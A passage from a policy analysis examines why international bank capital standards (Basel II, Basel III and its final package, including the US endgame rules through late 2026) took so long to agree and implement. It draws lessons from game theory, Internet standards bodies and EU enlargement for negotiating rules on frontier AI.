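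Lall concludes that large banks captured the process because they got involved first, and that the Committee adopted every one of their recommendations. The successive drafts support the view that these banks had great influence, but Lall overstates it. Supervisors had their own reasons for abandoning Basel I's crude categories, and German politicians, not international banks, forced the Committee to address lending to small firms. The Committee also kept a new capital charge for operational risk (losses from failures such as fraud or computer breakdowns), although it made the charge smaller and more flexible. Lall is more convincing about timing. After years of work on internal ratings, the Committee could hardly start again, so objections from smaller banks and developing countries had little effect. The long negotiation thus made early mistakes harder to correct.

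An earlier Basel II might not have helped. In *Banking on Basel* (2008), Tarullo asked whether banks would have been sounder if they had been fully applying it when the crisis began. The American impact study suggests that many large banks would have held less capital under Basel II, so the delay in the United States may have done some good. The stronger complaint is that simpler repairs had to wait for the whole package. During the negotiations, the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics argued that regulators had postponed until at least 2007 relatively easy fixes to known problems in Basel I.

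Basel II also fails the shelf-life test, because regulators took six years to negotiate it and found it inadequate within about four years of its publication. Transitional limits on how far large banks' capital could fall were due to last until the end of 2009, five and a half years after the text was published. In 2008 the Financial Stability Forum, the predecessor of the FSB, criticised "significant weaknesses" in the framework, and the Committee issued its first repairs in July 2009, before the transition was due to end.

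### Does slow consensus lead to wide adoption?

The best argument for patience is that countries are more likely to adopt rules they have had time to discuss and influence. More than 100 countries adopted Basel I, and many applied it to domestic banks as well as the international banks it was meant for. If slow consensus explains this success, an AI standard that took six years might still be more useful than a quick agreement among a few countries, because developers could not escape it by moving elsewhere.

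But Basel I spread across the world after a shorter negotiation among only twelve countries, with a single round of public consultation. Most of the countries that later adopted it had not helped negotiate it. They had other reasons to adopt it, including market pressure, as investors and foreign regulators came to expect banks to meet the Basel minimum. It was also short and simple to apply.

Wide adoption may have caused some of the later delay. *Basel II*, a paper on the 2004 framework, explains that the Committee had to consider a much wider range of banking systems when it revised the rules, because developing countries were now using rules designed for large international banks. The Committee consulted these countries but gave them no vote. India's central bank warned in 2001 that banks in emerging markets would face higher requirements because they could not qualify to use internal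 ratings, and China's central bank objected that the proposals mainly suited large banks in the G10. According to Lall, when five emerging economies raised such concerns at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

Consensus does benefit the Committee's members. A country that has agreed to a text finds it harder to reject the rules outright, and regulators who have worked together for years can coordinate better when they supervise the same bank. But these benefits do not guarantee prompt adoption. The United States chaired the Committee for most of the negotiation and agreed to the final text, yet its agencies needed more than three years to write their own rules.

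## Why the final Basel III rules are still not in force everywhere

The last part of Basel III has been delayed at a later stage than Basel II was. The Basel Committee agreed the text in December 2017 and wanted it in force by January 2022. In early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule, the United Kingdom was a few weeks from its start date, and the European Union was applying most of the package but not its market risk rules.

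### What the members agreed

The main Basel III text of December 2010 required banks to hold more and better capital but left them much of their freedom to measure risk with their own models, so banks with similar loans could still face quite different capital requirements. The 2017 package narrows that freedom. It bars banks from using the advanced internal-ratings approach for loans to large companies or other banks, and it replaces their models of operational risk with a single formula. It also revises the rules on credit valuation adjustment (CVA), which cover losses on derivatives when the other party's credit weakens.

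The most disputed element of the final Basel III rules is the output floor, which limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Suppose the standard weights give a bank risk-weighted assets of 1,000, while its own models give 600. At the 8% minimum, the bank would need capital of 80 under the standard weights and 48 under its models. The floor is 72.5% of the standard result, so the bank must count at least 725 in risk-weighted assets and hold at least 58 in capital.

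The Committee finished the market risk part separately, in January 2019. It had published an earlier version in 2016, but found problems and revised it before most countries had written it into law.

In March 2020 the Committee's oversight body postponed the whole package by a year, to 1 January 2023, because of Covid-19. The output floor was to start at 50% and rise in steps to 72.5% in January 2028. Even on the official timetable, the package would take ten years to go from text to full effect, more than twice as long as Basel I.

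### How many members apply the rules

The Basel Committee (2025) counted the members where the rules were in effect at the end of September 2025, almost three years after the start date:

| Part of the package | Share of 27 members with the rule in effect |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | About 80% |
| CVA | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% |

The count leaves out Russia, whose entry the Committee last updated in 2021. Nine of the other 27 members are the European Union and eight of its countries, which share one set of rules. The EU's credit risk rules took effect in January 2025, so one law accounts for most of the progress in the year before the count. The EU's delay on market risk also explains most of the gap between 80% and 40%. If the EU is counted once, there are 19 jurisdictions. Roughly two-thirds of them had the credit risk rules in effect, and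 about half had the market risk rules.

According to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, only about a third of Basel Committee members had fully implemented all the revised standards, and seven had yet to draft rules for at least one of them. Turkey and India had none of the revised rules in full effect.

The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that, as of 9 March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the standards or would do so "shortly", and the rest had communicated their plans. This figure combines rules in force with rules not yet in force and does not separate market risk from the other standards, so it cannot be compared with the September count.

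### The American "endgame"

Three agencies write capital rules for American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). They proposed their version of the package, which bankers call the "Basel III endgame", on 27 July 2023, five and a half years after the Committee published its text.

The agencies' proposal went further than the Committee's standards. Silicon Valley Bank had failed that March, and the proposal extended the stricter rules to banks of its size, those with at least $100 billion in assets. It also set risk weights for home mortgages 20 percentage points above the Committee's. The agencies estimated that banks would need 16% more equity capital overall, and the largest banks about 19% more. Two of the six Federal Reserve governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, voted against the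 proposal.

Large banks lobbied hard against the proposal, as the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 recalled in *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026). Their trade groups ran television advertisements warning of more expensive loans. They also argued that the agencies had broken administrative law by relying on unpublished data, an argument they could later use in a lawsuit. The agencies extended the comment period to January 2024 and collected more data. Housing and civil rights groups also objected to the proposed risk weights for mortgages.

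In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a softer version of the U.S. proposal. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9% instead of 19% and exempted banks with less than $250 billion in assets from most of the changes. The agencies never issued it. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, Barr gave up the supervision post in February 2025, and Michelle Bowman took it over that June.

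On 19 March 2026 the agencies started again, issuing three notices that rescinded the 2023 proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would lower requirements by about 5%, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Gayed's investment newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) reports that the largest banks would calculate one set of risk-based ratios instead of two, and that banks would face the market risk rules only once their trading assets and liabilities reached $5 billion, up from $1 billion. It also reports that required Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' equity) would fall by 4.3% at the bank subsidiaries of large regional groups and by 7.1% at banks with less than $100 billion in assets.

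The plan also omits the output floor, a reversal for the United States, which had argued for a high floor in the talks that led to the 2017 text. The plan came less than a year after the Committee's oversight body, on which the Federal Reserve sits, unanimously reaffirmed that members should implement "all aspects" of Basel III.

On 1 December 2026 Bowman told a US House committee that she expected the Federal Reserve to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). When Gayed wrote on 6 December, the Federal Reserve had scheduled the vote for 10 December. FDIC chairman Travis Hill had testified that all three agencies aimed to finish before the end of the year.

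Even after a vote, the proposal would give the largest banks a five-year transition, so they would probably not meet the full requirements before about 2032, more than fourteen years after the Committee agreed the text. The March proposal also set no start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to begin preparing.

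Lobbying explains only part of the delay. Nine years have passed since December 2017, and the agencies made no proposal for the first 67 months. The pandemic took up some of that time, and the Federal Reserve had no vice chair for supervision for nine months in 2021 and 2022. The second proposal came 32 months after the first. Lobbying probably changed the rule's content more than it delayed the rule, although a less ambitious proposal in 2023 might have become law before the election.

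### The waiting game

The American delay spread to other countries, because governments that were ready to act did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American rivals. A small example shows how countries that all want a common rule can still hold back. Countries A and B each decide whether to implement now or wait, and the numbers show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B:

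| | B implements | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A implements** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A waits** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both implement, because their banks are then safer and compete on equal terms. A country that implements alone gets the worst result, because its banks lose business to the other country's. A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B implements, A gets 4 by implementing and 3 by waiting, but if B waits, A gets 1 by implementing and 2 by waiting.

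The result therefore depends on what each country expects of the other. Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will implement. Implementing is better for A on average if:

*4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)*

This simplifies to *p* > ½. If moving alone gives A 0 instead of 1, *p* must exceed ⅔. A country can thus prefer the common rule, believe the other country is more likely than not to adopt it, and still rationally wait.

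Game theorists call this an assurance game. In such a game, a credible American start date could end the waiting, because each side does better by implementing if the other does too. If A got 5 instead of 3 for waiting while B implemented, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which waiting is best whatever the other side does, and even a firm promise from B would not persuade A to act.

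The British case fits the assurance game well. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, first planned to apply the rules from January 2025. It moved the date to July 2025, then to January 2026 and finally, in January 2025, to January 2027. It attributed the delay to 2027 to the need for more clarity about American plans, and also cited competitiveness and growth, which Parliament had made a secondary objective for it in 2023. At the same time, the PRA shortened the transition period so that the rules would still take full effect in January 2030. In July 2025 it proposed giving banks that use internal models for market risk another year, until January 2028.

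The EU introduced the credit and operational risk rules in January 2025 but postponed the market risk rules to January 2026 and then, in June 2025, to January 2027. EU law allowed the European Commission to postpone them by up to two years in total if other countries fell behind or departed from the standard. The Commission had now used both years, so in November 2025 it consulted on temporarily reducing the market risk requirements instead. The American decision on the output floor then created a new problem, because the EU had already adopted that part of the package. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the difficult decisions this left for the EU.

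Canada moved early, applying the rules from 2023 and planning to raise its output floor faster than the Committee required. In February 2025 its supervisor stopped the increases at 67.5% until further notice, because it was unclear when other countries would follow.

Rivalry with American banks is also a plausible reason why the market risk rules lag behind the credit risk rules. Large banks compete for trading business across borders and can book a trade in London, Paris or New York, whereas a mortgage lender mostly competes with others in the same country. A jurisdiction that adopts the rules before others therefore puts its banks at a greater disadvantage in trading than in mortgage lending. But the market risk rules are also technically harder, and the Committee finished them a year later, so some delay was likely anyway.

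The game explains only part of the delay. Most members implemented the credit risk rules without waiting for the United States, and competition with Wall Street seems unlikely to be the main reason for the delays in Turkey and India. The United States was not mainly waiting for others either. Its agencies were divided, and the countries that waited were reacting to that division.

### What monitoring and peer review can do

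In an assurance game, reliable information about other countries' plans is valuable. The Committee has tried to provide it for more than a decade through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which has three parts.

The Basel Committee checks how members implement its standards in three ways. First, it tracks whether they are on time by asking whether they have drafted, published and put into effect their version of each standard. The Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025) presents the answers in a colour-coded dashboard, with links to each country's rules. Second, a team of experts from other members compares a country's rules with the standard and grades them on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Third, the Committee compares what banks report to see whether differences in their risk-weighted assets come from real differences in risk or from how banks apply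 the rules.

Peer review has a fairly good record of getting countries to fix details in their rules. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that members had addressed most of the 98 flaws the Committee had identified in national rules, 32 of them "material", though some countries were slow to act. A regulator can usually correct a definition or fill a gap without a political fight. The prospect of a published grade gives it a reason to do so and an argument to use at home.

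Grades have less effect when a country departs from the standard on purpose. In December 2014 the Committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade. Two of the reasons were lower requirements for loans to small firms and an exemption from the CVA charge for many derivatives with companies. The EU kept both a decade later, when it wrote its law for the 2017 package. Its legislators evidently cared more about lending to European companies than about the grade.

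The reviews are also slow. The Basel Committee reviewed members' risk-based capital rules from 2012 to 2016 and one of its liquidity standards from 2014 to 2017. Its reviews of two further standards, on stable funding and large exposures, ran from 2018 to 2025. The last report in that round covered the United Kingdom, which the Committee graded "largely compliant" (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio*, 2025). Reviews of the rules on risk-weighted assets and leverage began in 2025. The Committee expects to publish reports on the United States in 2027 and 2029, and its final reports on Mexico, South Africa and Turkey in 2030, more than twelve years after the 2017 agreement.

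Reviewers cannot grade a rule that a country has not yet written, so only the dashboard applies to the late countries. Its effect on whether governments keep waiting is ambiguous. It reassures a government when most others have acted, but it also gives a reluctant government proof that its main competitor has not. No one has shown how much longer members would have taken without the dashboard. Its influence on the timing was limited at best, because the official start date passed without rules in several of the largest financial centres.

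### What non-binding status adds and what it saves

The Committee's standards are not binding, so each member negotiates them again at home. Banks that lost an argument in Basel can raise it again in Washington or Brussels, where legislators and courts also have a say. The United Kingdom gives a rough idea of how much delay this adds. It will start applying the rules five years after the Committee's original date. The pandemic postponement accounts for one of those years, and the other four came from national rule-making and waiting for the United States.

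Binding rules would have removed some of this delay. If a treaty had fixed a common start date that countries could not change alone, the PRA would have had less reason to wait for American plans. Some delay would probably have remained, since the EU postponed its market risk rules under a regulation that binds its member states.

Making the standards non-binding saves time earlier, during negotiation. Talks on the 2017 package stalled at the start of that year because the United States wanted an output floor of about 75% and several European countries, especially France, wanted a lower one. They settled on 72.5% in December. Negotiators can accept such a number more easily when their own legislatures do not have to approve it first and can still change it later. With a binding text, they would have needed political backing at home for every important figure, and the agreement would probably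 have come later or asked less of banks. Nobody can test this, but the United States later decided to drop the floor, which suggests how fragile the backing for the compromise was.

Because the Basel standards are not binding, part of the delay shifts from negotiating the rules to writing them into national law. This is tolerable for bank capital because a mortgage in 2026 is much like a mortgage in 2017, so the rules are still useful when they arrive, although banks hold less capital in the meantime than the Committee intended. The shift would do more harm for a standard on frontier AI, because drafters can update tests and thresholds while they are still negotiating, but not while countries wait for their rivals to act.

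## Whether more members make agreement slower

Twelve countries negotiated the Basel Committee's first capital accord, while a new standard today needs the consent of 28 jurisdictions. An AI agreement under the United Nations could involve 193 countries. If every additional member caused more delay, only small groups could hope to keep up with frontier AI. Studies of Internet standards and EU laws suggest that conflicting interests delay agreement more than the number of members does, although the evidence on the effect of numbers is mixed.

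### The arithmetic of unanimity

In the simplest model, each of *n* members accepts a draft with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single objection sends the draft back. Then:

*chance that everyone accepts = p^n*

*average number of drafts needed = 1 / p^n*

| Members | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (countries on the Basel Committee before 2009) | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |
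| 28 (jurisdictions on it now) | 19 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 45 (institutions on it now) | 115 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 193 (United Nations) | 680 million | 20,000 | 7 |

At three meetings a year, going from two drafts to four would delay the Basel Committee by about eight months. Hertz and Leuffen (2009), in *Gridlock after Enlargement?*, describe a related prediction from voting power theory that the EU will pass fewer laws as it grows, because each proposal becomes less likely to pass.

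Under the formula, if a single country becomes half as likely to accept a draft, the average number of drafts doubles. At *p* = 0.95, adding 14 ordinary members has about the same effect.

The enormous numbers of drafts calculated for the United Nations are unrealistic, partly because drafters learn from objections. If each new draft halves every member's chance of objecting, starting from 5%, then 193 members need about five drafts on average instead of 20,000, and 13 members need fewer than two.

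Members also influence each other. Small countries often follow a larger ally or negotiate as a bloc. Ten blocs at *p* = 0.95 would need fewer than two drafts on average. A few leaders can prepare a deal in advance, as the United States and the United Kingdom did for Basel I. Countries can also trade, accepting a clause they dislike in return for one they want.

Finally, a country that mildly dislikes a draft can stay silent without preventing consensus. According to *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009), the International Organization for Standardization defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important party. So *p* is the chance that a member does not care enough to block the draft. That chance may be closer to 0.99 than to 0.95 on most subjects and far lower on a few.

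A voting rule would make an even bigger difference. If a draft needs only 20 of 27 members to support it, a draft with *p* = 0.95 passes at the first attempt more than 99.99% of the time.

### Delay as a contest of patience

Members sometimes block a draft because they expect to get a better one by holding out. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Two sponsors each propose a standard, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. They cannot compromise or pay each other. If a standard of quality *q* wins, its sponsor gets *Wq* and the other sponsor gets *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Both prefer either standard to none, but they value an agreement less the later it comes.

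A sponsor with a good proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. The sponsor of the weaker proposal gives up first, and the better standard wins. How long this takes depends on the sponsors' vested interest:

*v = (W − L) / L*

When *v* is close to zero, neither side cares much whose proposal wins and they agree almost at once.

For example, suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both sides discount the future at a rate *r* of 10% a year. Solving the model for this case, a sponsor with quality *q* gives up after this many years:

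*t = −(v / r) × ln(1 − q²)*

If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1. A sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.5 then gives up after 2.9 years, and one with a proposal of quality 0.8 gives up after about 10 years. The contest therefore lasts longest when both proposals are good, even though that is when the choice between them matters least. Doubling *v* doubles the time each sponsor waits before giving up.

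Because of this loss, it can be better to stop the contest early. Farrell and Simcoe consider a neutral participant who cannot judge the proposals but can pick one at random. In the example, the best time to pick is after about 14 months, when sponsors with a quality below one third have already given up, or after about 10 months if *v* is 2. A hard government deadline can serve the same purpose, as can a rule that lets neutral members cast the deciding votes. International regulators would find it hard to use such a rule, since nearly every member has its own firms to consider.

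Making delay more harmful to the negotiators does not solve the problem either. If *r* doubles, both sides give up in half the time but still lose the same share of the agreement's value. In AI, much of the harm from a late rule would fall on people outside the negotiation, so the negotiators may not feel even that pressure to settle sooner.

The model fits Basel only in part, because regulators can split the difference on a number, as they did with the output floor, or allow two methods side by side. The model also assumes that a side holds out because its proposal is good. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other things affect how long a side will hold out. Small firms, for instance, are often keener to have a standard than large ones, so waiting may favour the large firms' proposals. The long Basel II talks weakened the rules on securitisation, which shows how badly waiting can work as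 a way to select good proposals. For AI, the countries with the leading developers may find it easiest to wait.

### What slowed down Internet standards

Technical standards can take as long to develop as bank rules. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991. The best evidence on why consensus takes so long comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards that computers use to communicate over the Internet. Its working groups need only "rough consensus", and each group's chair decides whether the group has reached it.

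Twenty-one people attended the first IETF meeting in 1986, and by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 (Simcoe 2006, *Delay and de jure standardization*). Over the same period, the Internet became commercial and standards took longer to complete. The slowdown could have come from higher attendance, harder technical problems, or companies fighting over whose technology would become the standard.

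*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) separates these causes by comparing IETF standards with a control group. The control group is the documents the IETF publishes that are not standards, such as experimental proposals and advice on how to use a standard. They go through the same review, often in the same working group, but nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both kinds of document, while commercial conflict should delay only the standards.

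Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that IETF groups received between 1993 and 2003. Standards took 774 days on average from first submission to final revision, and the other documents took 595. Simcoe measured commercial interest in each group as the share of organisations on its mailing list that had company-type Internet addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation delayed a standard by 7.8 days, compared with the control documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to 234 days, or about eight months. Simcoe's other methods gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the total could be from four months to a year. Authors sometimes turn a controversial standard into a document with no official status to get it published, which makes the control group a weaker comparison. The method that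 gave the highest figure corrects for this.

The effect was strongest where the technology was changing fastest. It was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products, than for the older rules for moving data across the network. If AI is similar, the standards needed most quickly will also provoke the most conflict.

Commercial conflict explains only part of the slowdown, however. The time needed for a standard rose by 49 days a year and the time for the control documents by 31, so well over half of the increase was common to both. Growth in membership may have contributed to this shared increase, as may busier reviewers and more complex technology, but the study cannot separate their effects.

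Simcoe also gives a theoretical reason why larger groups might not be slower. In a big committee, each member's proposal has only a small chance of winning, so members have less to gain from holding out. In Simcoe's model, adding members can therefore lengthen or shorten the delay.

### What happened when the EU grew

The European Union grew from nine members in 1976 to 27 by 2007, and it records when each law was proposed and adopted. Political scientists have studied these records with survival analysis, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass at each point in time. They disagree about how enlargement affected the speed of lawmaking.

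Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, studied all the directives, regulations and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. They found that a larger membership slows law-making, and argued that it makes decisions harder to organise. But Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, found that enlargement had sped up the most important types of law. Qualified majority voting, which lets a large majority of countries outvote the rest, had also sped them up. Golub also found that laws took longer when governments' preferences were extremely different and when the European Parliament was given more power.

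The largest test was in 2004, when ten countries joined the European Union at once. Toshkov (2017), in *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement*, compared laws proposed before and after 1 May 2004 that needed the approval of both governments and Parliament. Overall, they took about equally long. Directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law, passed faster. After the enlargement, more than 60% passed within two years, compared with slightly less than 50% before. Governments, alone or with Parliament, adopted about a fifth fewer directives after the enlargement but more decisions.

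Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, studied 1,124 directives from 1990 to 2019 and also found no significant effect of the 2004 enlargement. Only the 1995 enlargement, when Austria, Finland and Sweden joined, slowed law-making. The number of new members alone probably can't explain this, since ten countries joined in 2004.

The studies' findings differ partly because they cover different years and laws. Hertz and Leuffen had less than three years of data after the 2004 enlargement, and Golub had none. Hertz and Leuffen counted many routine decisions, while Golub's result concerns major laws.

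A deeper problem is that the EU has enlarged only a few times and changed in other ways as it grew. After 2004, for example, governments and Parliament increasingly settled laws early in informal talks. A study that does not fully account for this will underestimate any delay from enlargement. Parliament's powers also grew, and unless a study fully accounts for that, it may attribute delay to enlargement that those powers caused. The Commission may also have held back proposals it expected the larger group to reject, which would not appear in the data. Toshkov concludes that nobody can isolate the effect of enlargement from everything else that happened.

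Researchers agree more widely that divergent interests cause delay. Klüver and Sagarzazu (2013), in *Ideological congruency and decision-making speed*, found that laws took longer when the EU's institutions were further apart ideologically. Toshkov reports that they found no effect from the number of countries. In most policy areas, the countries that joined the EU in 2004 split along existing lines of conflict, though they often sided with each other on asylum and climate change.

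In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge simulated governments that join coalitions to avoid being outvoted. Talks in the simulation took longer when there were more negotiators or when negotiators were more patient, but how much their preferences differed barely mattered. Häge presents this as a hypothesis to test and accepts the earlier finding that diverging preferences delay real laws.

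The EU evidence is also a poor guide to consensus bodies, because a government that fears losing a vote has a reason to compromise. Adding members may slow agreement more when decisions must be unanimous. *How the EU wheels kept on turning* reports that foreign relations and justice and home affairs, which both still depended largely on unanimity, suffered most after the 2004 enlargement. These were also sensitive subjects, so the voting rule may not have been the main cause. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that the voting rule made no difference to the speed of directives after 2004.

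### The Basel Committee before and after 2009

The Basel Committee had twelve member countries when it began negotiating Basel II and thirteen after Spain joined in 2001. In 2009 it admitted 14 more jurisdictions, including China, India and Brazil, which brought the total to 27. Under the simple formula, with *p* at 0.95, this expansion should have doubled the number of drafts.

The Basel Committee was faster after it enlarged. It published Basel III 27 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, while the smaller Committee published Basel II 60 months after its first proposal. These figures understate the difference, because the Basel II count starts later in the process. But the financial crisis had given every member a strong reason to agree, so enlargement may still have slowed agreement.

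Comparing Basel III with the 2017 package is more informative, because the membership was almost the same. In 2017 the talks stalled over the output floor. So the same group could be quick or slow depending on how much its members disagreed.

The longest known hold-ups also came from countries that had been on the Committee since the 1970s. Germany threatened to veto Basel II over loans to small firms, and the United States and France took opposite sides in the dispute over the output floor. These disagreements would have arisen even if the Committee had included only these three countries.

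A larger membership has not ensured that countries apply the rules, either. Turkey and India, which joined in 2009, are among the slowest to adopt the final Basel III package, but the United States, a founding member, is also late.

### The United Nations and smaller clubs

The United Nations is trying the most inclusive approach to AI. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, according to an opinion piece in UN Today. The dialogue does not write binding rules, yet its first meeting came more than 21 months after members agreed in principle to create it. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 129 days, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about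 five times in that period.

According to UN Today, a binding global regime is unlikely soon because the states involved have competing interests. Those states might agree on a general text fairly quickly. Detailed tests and thresholds would probably take much longer, given that thirteen countries with decades of shared experience needed five years for Basel II.

An AI framework depends less on agreement among all 193 UN members than on the few countries that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, and countries can conclude a treaty without waiting for everyone to join, but neither would bind a country that refused.

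A smaller group could avoid some of the delay. UN Today suggests that a coalition of major powers could agree on risk categories and thresholds, coordinate model evaluations and share incident reports. Its speed would depend on its members. Countries that already agree can act within months, as several small-group AI declarations have shown, but such a group may leave out the most important developers.

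A pact between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development, but the two are rivals. If each had only a 0.3 probability of accepting a given draft, they would need 11 drafts on average, slightly more than 45 members would need if each had a 0.95 probability of accepting.

A club's rules can also spread beyond its members, as Basel I's did through market pressure. An AI club with large markets could require any company that sells there to follow its standard. This would work less well for models that a company uses only internally and for models whose weights anyone can download.

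Countries left out of the club could reasonably object. An AI-assisted cyberattack can hit a country that has no frontier developer and had no say in the rules. The club may also write rules that suit its own firms, as India's and China's central banks believed the Basel Committee was doing in 2001. Excluded countries have less reason to adopt the standard or help enforce it.

Standard-setters could limit the problem by starting with the countries that host the leading developers, consulting the others, and admitting them once a first text exists. The new members would then have a say in revisions, which could soon matter more than the original text because AI changes quickly. The Basel Committee grew in roughly this order, though it took 35 years.

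## What the 2008 crisis did to the speed of agreement

The Basel Committee finished Basel III much faster than Basel II, although its membership had just doubled. The obvious explanation is the financial crisis, which became acute when Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Some researchers hope a crisis could break the deadlock over international AI rules in the same way.

### From Lehman to Basel III

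The Basel Committee's own history dates most of the technical steps. The leaders of the G20 countries met five times in the same period.

| Month | Months after Lehman | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 0 | The Committee publishes principles on liquidity, a bank's ability to make payments when they fall due |
| November 2008 | 2 | G20 leaders meet for the first time, in Washington, and agree on an action plan |
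| April 2009 | 7 | In London, the leaders set up the FSB to replace the Financial Stability Forum |
| July 2009 | 10 | The Committee repairs Basel II's rules on trading books and complex securitisations |
| September 2009 | 12 | In Pittsburgh, the leaders call for new capital rules by the end of 2010 |
| December 2009 | 15 | The Committee publishes drafts on capital and liquidity |
| July 2010 | 22 | The Committee's oversight body agrees on the overall design |
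| September 2010 | 24 | The oversight body sets the new capital ratios |
| November 2010 | 26 | G20 leaders endorse the package in Seoul |
| December 2010 | 27 | The Committee publishes the text of Basel III |

The biggest change was to how much common equity, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, banks must hold. Under the old rules, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 could hold as little as 20 in common equity. Basel III raised this minimum to 45 and added a buffer of 25. A bank that uses up part of the buffer can keep operating but must limit payouts such as dividends. Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with all of a bank's assets regardless of risk, and two liquidity requirements.

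### Why the members agreed so quickly

The Committee had begun much of the work before Lehman failed. It issued its liquidity principles in the same month, September 2008, and could hardly have written them in the two weeks after the failure. The Financial Stability Forum had called for those principles in April 2008, along with higher capital requirements for trading books and complex securitisations, which the Committee adopted in July 2009. Members had no comparable international draft for a leverage ratio or numerical liquidity requirements, and they left these parts open longest. This contrast within a single package is good evidence that existing drafts saved time.

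Deadlines set by heads of government also seem to have sped up agreement. The Committee had repeatedly missed its own dates for Basel II, but it met the Pittsburgh deadline with two weeks to spare. All the leaders had made a public promise, so each country had more reason to expect the others to act, which matters in an assurance game. The leaders had less control over implementation. They had aimed for the end of 2012, but the European Union and the United States both began applying the rules in January 2014.

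The losses made it hard to defend the existing rules. Every major economy had failing banks and frozen credit at the same time. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, identifies this shared harm as one reason governments cooperated. Their interests still conflicted, however. In July 2010 one country, which the press identified as Germany, withheld its agreement to the design until it knew the ratios and the length of the phase-in.

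The evidence that banks lost influence is mixed. They had won lower requirements on several points during the Basel II talks, while Basel III more than tripled the common equity they needed. But the Institute of International Finance warned in June 2010 that the reforms would slow growth and eliminate millions of jobs, and in July the oversight body softened the draft. For example, it let banks count some expected tax savings as common equity, up to a limit, if the savings arose because tax and accounting rules record costs at different times. Banks could still influence how capital was defined and when the rules took effect, though they could no longer prevent an increase in capital requirements.

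### What the speed cost

The members reached agreement partly by giving banks a long time to comply. The new capital requirements began in 2013 and rose in steps until January 2019. Regulators had a good reason to phase them in, since banks forced to raise capital quickly during a weak recovery might have cut lending instead. The phase-in also made the requirements acceptable to countries whose banks were short of capital.

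| Standard | First public draft to agreed text | Agreed text to planned full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 7 months | 54 months |
| Basel II | 60 months | 66 months |
| Basel III (2010 text) | 12 months | 96 months |

The first column leaves out the work done before a public draft, which took more than three years for Basel I and, counting from Lehman's failure, 15 months for Basel III. Even so, the crisis clearly shortened the negotiation but not the later stages. Almost 80% of the ten years and three months between Lehman's failure and the 2010 rules taking full effect came after the members had agreed on the text.

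The Committee also left parts of the text unfinished, including two liquidity requirements. The first makes banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The Committee revised it in January 2013 to count more kinds of assets and phase it in until 2019. It completed the second, on stable long-term funding, in October 2014. The leverage ratio had a trial period until 2017.

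The most serious omission in the 2010 text concerned the models banks use to measure risk. The text raised the required capital ratio and tightened the definition of capital, but mostly left banks free to shrink their risk-weighted assets with their own credit risk models. According to the Basel Committee, many people had lost faith in banks' reported ratios at the peak of the crisis. Yet the Committee didn't turn to how banks calculate risk-weighted assets until 2011, and it finished in 2017, in the package that some members have still not put into law.

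Basel Committee members settled the ratios within 24 months of Lehman's failure, but needed another seven years to agree on the calculations behind them. The calculations were technically harder and would have taken longer in any case. But by 2017 the fear caused by the crisis had also faded, and the talks stalled over the output floor in a way the 2010 talks had not.

### The case for preparing for an AI crisis

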